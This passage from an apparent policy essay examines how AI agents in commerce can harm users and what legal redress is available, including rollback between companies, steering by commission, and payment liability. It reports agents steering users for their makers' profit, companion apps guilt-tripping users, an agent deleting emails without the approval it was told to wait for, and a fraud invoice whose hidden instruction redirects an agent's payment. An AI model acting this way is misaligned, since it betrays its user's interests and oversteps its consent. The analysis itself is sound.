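For example, a bakery's agent orders 20 tonnes of flour instead of 2. Within a minute, the mill's agent reserves the flour, turns down another customer and hires a lorry. The bakery notices the mistake an hour later. If it rolls back its own database, it erases its record of the order, but the mill still has one and still expects payment. The bakery has to ask the mill to release the flour, and the mill has to ask the haulier to cancel the lorry. The haulier charges £300 and the mill wants £500 for the sale it refused, so the bakery pays £800 to cancel an order it could have corrected for free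 in the first few seconds.

Reid and colleagues recommend controls that the companies must agree on in advance. Before a deal becomes binding, each agent could issue a structured statement of the terms. A monitor could alert someone if a statement listed 20 tonnes for a bakery that normally buys 2. The companies could also agree on a clearance period, during which either side can withdraw.

A clearance period works only if the mill's agent treats the order as provisional and waits before it hires the lorry and turns away customers, because those actions create costs at once. If four companies in a supply chain each wait two hours before passing an order on, the last one receives it at least six hours late. They could avoid most of this delay by passing the order on at once, marked as provisional, and sharing one two-hour period.

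When an error gets through anyway, the companies need to find everything that depends on it. Reid and colleagues suggest taint tracing, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and passes the label on at every step. The mill could then find the lorry booking that resulted from the bakery's order. Jenkins and colleagues warn that another company may control the logs a supervisor needs, so the agreement should also cover who can see the logs.

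A data leak is harder to undo. The companies can agree on a joint response plan, and the recipient can promise to delete what it received, but the sender can't reliably check that every copy is gone. If the recipient's agent has already used the data to reject someone for a loan, deleting it won't reverse that decision.

If the companies can't agree on whether to cancel a deal, their contract can name an arbitrator and state what evidence will count. Arbitration may settle who pays, but the agents keep acting on the deal's result in the meantime. Reid and colleagues don't measure how much loss any of these controls would prevent or recover.

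On the open internet there may be no contract to rely on. The operator of a public directory can withdraw a compromised tool, but this doesn't reverse what agents have already done with it. For instance, deleting the malicious package that a Claude model published in 2026 prevented new installations but didn't undo the 15 that had already happened.

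## How exploited users can get a remedy

An agent can harm its user without anything seeming to go wrong. If it books her a worse hotel because the hotel pays the agent's maker a commission, the booking and payment go through and no error is logged. She may never learn that she could have had a better room for less.

### How an agent can work against its user

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and that the more it adapts to one person, the harder it may be to detect when it steers them.

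*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), uses Amazon as its main example. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature buys goods from other shops while the customer stays in Amazon's app. Since May 2026, Alexa for Shopping has combined this feature with the customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon would gain if the agent favoured its own products or its advertisers', and it doesn't tell users how the agent weighs these against alternatives. The brief doesn't measure whether the agent steers anyone towards those products.

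Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured steering in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People using the search page chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than chance. Those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them did so 61.2% of the time. Most people didn't notice the promotion, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

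The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so the experiment doesn't show how much steering harms buyers. But these people made the final choice themselves, and an agent that buys on its own doesn't have to persuade the buyer first.

An agent may also have information about how much its user is willing to pay. Suppose a woman tells her agent that she must reach Glasgow by Friday for a funeral and can spend up to £300. If the agent passes this on to a seller who would have accepted £180, the seller can ask for £290. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* raises the possibility that shops' agents will set prices by what each customer is willing to pay, and the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing". Shoppers can't easily detect such pricing, because each sees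 only her own price. In 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative used 437 volunteers to compare grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart, and found differences of up to 23% for the same item. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random, not by personal data, and it soon ended its price tests.

Software can exploit affection too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells from users of six companion apps. Around 40% of the apps' replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Companion apps provide company rather than carry out tasks, but an agent with a similar personality could use the same tactics to keep someone paying for a subscription.

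Even a loyal agent can make harmful mistakes. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a Meta security researcher who asked her agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. She noticed, but a man whose agent switches him to an energy tariff that costs £12 more a month might not find out for years.

### One complaint about a hotel

Suppose Priya, who lives in Leicester, asks a booking agent called Wren for the best-value hotel near Edinburgh's main station for three nights, at no more than £600. Wren books a non-refundable room for £540, and the hotel pays Wren's maker a 12% commission, or £64.80. A better-reviewed hotel on the same street had rooms for £390 for the same stay, but it pays no commission. Priya hears about the cheaper hotel from a colleague and wants her £150 back.

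Priya starts by complaining to Wren's maker, because that costs nothing. The maker can reply that Wren stayed under £600 and that "best value" is a matter of opinion. Priya can't prove otherwise without records of how Wren ranked the hotels, so she will probably get a refusal or a voucher. British consumers can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but that right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

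Next, Priya tries her card issuer. It can reverse a payment through chargeback, a card network procedure, usually if the customer applies within 120 days. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes a credit card company liable alongside the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation, if the item costs over £100 and up to £30,000. Neither helps much here, because the hotel provided the room it had advertised and Priya's complaint is about the agent's choice.

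She can take the issuer's refusal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. It decides what is fair and reasonable, and its decision binds the issuer if she accepts it. But the issuer did little wrong, and the ombudsman can't consider a complaint about Wren's maker unless the maker provides a financial service within its remit. More makers may soon provide such services. The Financial Conduct Authority has warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

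Regulators can help users as a group more than they can help Priya. In a statement on Meta's agent Muse, the CMA (2026) invited users to report problems with any AI agent through an online form. The CMA can investigate a pattern of complaints but doesn't decide individual ones.

Priya would pay about £60 in small claims court fees, which she would get back if she won. She would have to show that the maker probably misled her or did its work carelessly. English law has given individuals a right to compensation for misleading statements and aggressive selling, but generally not for a failure to mention something. A hidden commission is therefore harder to sue over than an advertisement that promises "always the best deal".

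A group claim would spread the cost, but England has no general procedure for one person to sue over a breach of consumer law on behalf of everyone harmed except those who opt out. It has one for competition law, which would help only if Wren's maker had broken that law, for example by abusing a dominant position.

| Route | Cost to Priya | Typical time | What has to be proved | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
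| Wren's maker | Nothing | Days or weeks | Whatever the maker asks for | Refusal or a voucher |
| Card issuer | Nothing | Weeks or months | She didn't consent, or the hotel broke its contract | Refusal |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Nothing | Several months | The issuer treated her unfairly | Refusal |
| CMA | Nothing | Often years | The CMA must establish a breach of consumer law | No individual ruling, but possibly refunds for all users |
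| Small claims court | About £60 | About a year | The maker probably misled her or was careless, and this cost her money | Uncertain, and poor without Wren's records |
| Group claim | Usually nothing | Several years | The maker broke the law in the same way for everyone | A small payment, if any |

### What Air Canada's chatbot got wrong

Priya's chances in court would be much better if Wren had told her something false. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund.

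In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes, called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the website over another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including C$651 in damages.

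The ruling came some 15 months after the false answer and doesn't bind other courts, but it is a good early sign that companies can't disown their software's statements to customers. Moffatt had a screenshot of a clear misstatement, and the company that ran the chatbot had also sold the ticket. Priya's case is different because her evidence is a receipt for a room she got, and the company that chose the room for her isn't the one that sold it.

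### Where complaints stop

To get redress for harm from an AI system, a person has to recognise the harm, find the right place to complain, collect evidence and then decide whether to accept the answer. Nobody appears to have counted how many complaints about agents fail at each step. For steering, most people probably fail at the first step, because they never learn that they have anything to complain about.

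An American hiring case shows how hard it can be to recognize unfair treatment. iTutorGroup's software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, but each rejection looked ordinary by itself. One applicant exposed the rule by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. A user could test an agent in a similar way by making the same request from two accounts, but few people will do that for a purchase as small as a hotel booking.

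People who do notice they've been exploited may not know where to complain. Priya's complaint involves a technology company, a hotel and a bank, and a different regulator deals with each. The evidence may also belong to the company she is complaining about. Teachers in Houston had this problem when software rated their performance. They couldn't check their scores because the supplier treated its method as a trade secret.

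Finally, the refund may not be worth the effort. Suppose Priya expects a court claim to take ten hours, values her time at £15 an hour and has an even chance of winning. On average she would gain £75, lose £30 in fees and spend £150 worth of time, so it would be sensible for her to take the voucher.

Wren's maker may have treated 200,000 customers in the same way. Together they have lost £30 million, and the maker has earned almost £13 million in commission. If 1% of them complain and the maker refunds each one in full, it pays only £300,000 and has little financial reason to change how Wren ranks hotels.

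### Permission in general but not in particular

Priya let Wren spend up to £600. If it had spent £740, she would have a stronger complaint, but payment law would still make her case difficult because she had consented to a purchase, though not to one above £600.

In the United States, whether a user can recover a payment depends on the type of card she used. For credit cards, federal law limits the holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A user who gives an agent her card details may have given it apparent authority, since a shop can't see any spending limit she set for the agent. She may still be able to dispute the charge if she didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. To do so, she must write to the card issuer within 60 days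 of getting the first statement that shows the charge.

Debit cards give users less protection. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. But under the official commentary on the rules, a consumer who gives someone access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Regulators had relatives and colleagues in mind, and it remains unsettled whether the rule applies to software, which is not a person.

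At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Wells Fargo has told its customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026)). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that other major banks are moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and that lawyers expect litigation. The attorney's position seems fairer when an agent clearly exceeds a spending limit, because only the provider can fix the software.

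British banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payment is authorised only if she consented to it, but RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* points out that she can consent in advance without approving each transaction. The bank can therefore argue that Priya consented to Wren's payments when she authorised it, while she can reply that her consent only went up to £600.

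Another British rule may help her. A customer who agreed to a card payment without knowing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. The rule suits charges such as a final car hire bill. It could also apply when an agent overspends, although the bank might reply that Wren had agreed to the exact amount for her.

Losses from fraud are even harder to recover. RUSI imagines a small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the agent follows it. The business had authorised the agent to pay invoices, so the bank may refuse to refund the payment as unauthorised. Britain also requires banks to reimburse customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a transfer, but those rules refer to deceiving "a consumer", and here the fraudster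 deceived only software. The business might therefore get no refund under either set of rules.

Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might treat agent fraud like these scams. The sending and receiving banks would then split the cost equally, up to £85,000. That would protect customers well but make banks pay for weaknesses in agents they neither built nor chose. It would be more reasonable for the agent's maker to bear part of the cost.

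The British government asked in July 2026 whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for payments made by AI agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons thinks the main issue is when a payment goes beyond what the payer authorised, whether because the agent invented a fact or pursued its goal too zealously.

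### What a signed instruction can prove

The mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol would make some of these disputes much easier to resolve. In the version launched in September 2025, a customer who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later signs an intent mandate setting conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. A third record shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

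If Priya had signed an intent mandate for £600, the bank could compare it with the £740 charge and see the breach at once. But the £540 booking would pass the same check, because software can compare two prices far more easily than it can decide whether a hotel was the best value. A cart mandate could weaken her case, because the maker could answer a complaint about steering by showing that she had signed for that hotel.

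A card network can also promise refunds without waiting for the law to require them. In April 2026, American Express introduced protection for purchases made by AI agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes it as the first such protection offered by a card scheme.

### When the seller insists on the contract

Even if the bank returns the money, the seller may insist that the user has a contract and still owes the price. Linklaters' *Agentic payments* treats a user's rights to undo a payment her agent started as an open question.

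Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets electronic agents form contracts even if no human reviewed the terms. The Act lets a person cancel after making a mistake with another party's electronic agent, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received and not have benefited from it. This protects someone who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated system, but it doesn't clearly protect someone whose own agent makes that mistake.

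When the buyer's own agent makes the error, the buyer's remedy depends largely on what the seller knew. English law generally lets a buyer escape a contract if the seller knew she was mistaken about its terms. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, includes a similar rule for automated systems. Applied to a purchase, it stops a seller from relying on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected her agent to place it and the seller knew or should have known this. The rule might cover an order for 400 kettles to a private flat, but it would not cover Wren's £740 booking, because hotels sell rooms at that price every day.

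### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want US law to treat developers and deployers of some agents as fiduciaries. A fiduciary must put another person's interests before its own, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would fall on the companies because an agent has no assets to pay a judgment.

It would include at least four obligations. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. They could not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use the data for anything except carrying out the user's instructions. The agent would also need the user's agreement before taking certain high-stakes actions.

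The second obligation matches Priya's complaint almost exactly, and the brief gives the example of an agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel. But the proposal would start with regulated fields such as health care and finance, so it might not cover Wren for years. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that courts would impose the duty on their own, so Congress would have to pass it.

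A 2025 UK Supreme Court ruling supports that doubt. The court held that car dealers who arranged loans in return for hidden commissions owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interests. One borrower still won under consumer credit law, partly because the commission equalled 55% of what he paid for the credit. A company that advertises its agent as working for the user would be in a weaker position than a car dealer, but it could also argue that it was plainly pursuing its own interests.

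Loyalty is also difficult to define. An agent may recommend a more expensive hotel because its rooms are quieter, and commissions can pay for an agent that users get for free. The proposal allows both, because it bans only steering that materially harms the user. An inspector could check for such steering by sending the agent the same requests with and without commissions and comparing its choices.

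Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits wouldn't enforce the duty well, because users can't see a breach and each user loses little. They therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require providers to register with the FTC and would ban conduct that benefits an agent's provider to the user's detriment.

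### The case that existing law is enough

The CMA thinks consumer law already applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. It is probably already unlawful for an agent to steer or mislead people against their economic interests, so a new duty might mainly add cost and confusion. The CMA also thinks sweeping regulation could hold back innovation.

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to order redress and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court, as Pinsent Masons explains. It can also act before anyone complains. Meta made Muse's terms fairer after several weeks of discussions with the CMA, which announced the changes the day the agent launched in the UK in November 2026. The CMA has not yet had to show that it can detect steering by an agent already in use.

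American regulators have dealt with similar problems under old laws. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for children's purchases in mobile apps. The FTC alleged that Apple had not told parents that entering a password once allowed further purchases for 15 minutes. On that account, the parents had given something close to general permission without approving each purchase. In 2025 Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement, including $1.5 billion in refunds, over claims that it had tricked people into joining Prime and made it hard to cancel.

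These cases are strong evidence that existing law can address misleading design and return money to millions of people, although the Amazon settlement came more than two years after the FTC sued. They are weaker evidence about steering, because parents and Prime members could find the charges on their bills. Existing law looks sufficient for wrongs that customers can see, but to find hidden wrongs such as steering, regulators would need to test agents themselves and obtain the makers' commission records.

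### Automatic refunds, group claims and an ombudsman

Automatic refunds suit overspending best. If a purchase breaks a limit in a signed instruction, the agent's provider could be required to return the money within a few days, whether or not the user complains. Software can check this cheaply, and the signed limit makes false claims harder. For steering, a regulator would have to establish the breach first, but could then identify the victims from the provider's own records. Returning Wren's commission would give each customer £64.80, less than the £150 each lost, but it would take away the maker's profit.

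Group claims can deter companies even when few victims receive money. A 2019 FTC study of American class actions found that only 9% of people filed a claim in the typical settlement that required one. In a British case over train fares, passengers claimed about £216,000 of a settlement worth up to £25 million. A court could get money to more victims by ordering direct payments, since agents' makers usually know how to pay their users.

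Companies can also use their terms to prevent group claims. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a dispute over $30 of sales tax on a phone advertised as free, the US Supreme Court upheld a contract that required customers to bring disputes individually. The EU's Representative Actions Directive, by contrast, lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over breaches of the AI Act.

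The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed an AI ombudsman for Britain in 2023. The ombudsman could give users a single place to complain, and it could demand an agent's records and notice when many people reported the same fault. Membership would have to be compulsory, because the companies with the worst agents would be the least likely to volunteer. Osborne Clarke's *Consumer law* (2026) notes the start of a new British regime for settling consumer disputes out of court, but most traders can still decline to take part.

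Investigating a £150 dispute could easily cost more than £150. The Financial Ombudsman Service charges firms several hundred pounds for most cases beyond a free allowance. The fee gives firms a reason to settle good claims early, though it may also push them to pay some bad ones. An AI ombudsman could charge firms in the same way. It would help Priya, who heard about the cheaper hotel, more than the 198,000 customers who never complained.
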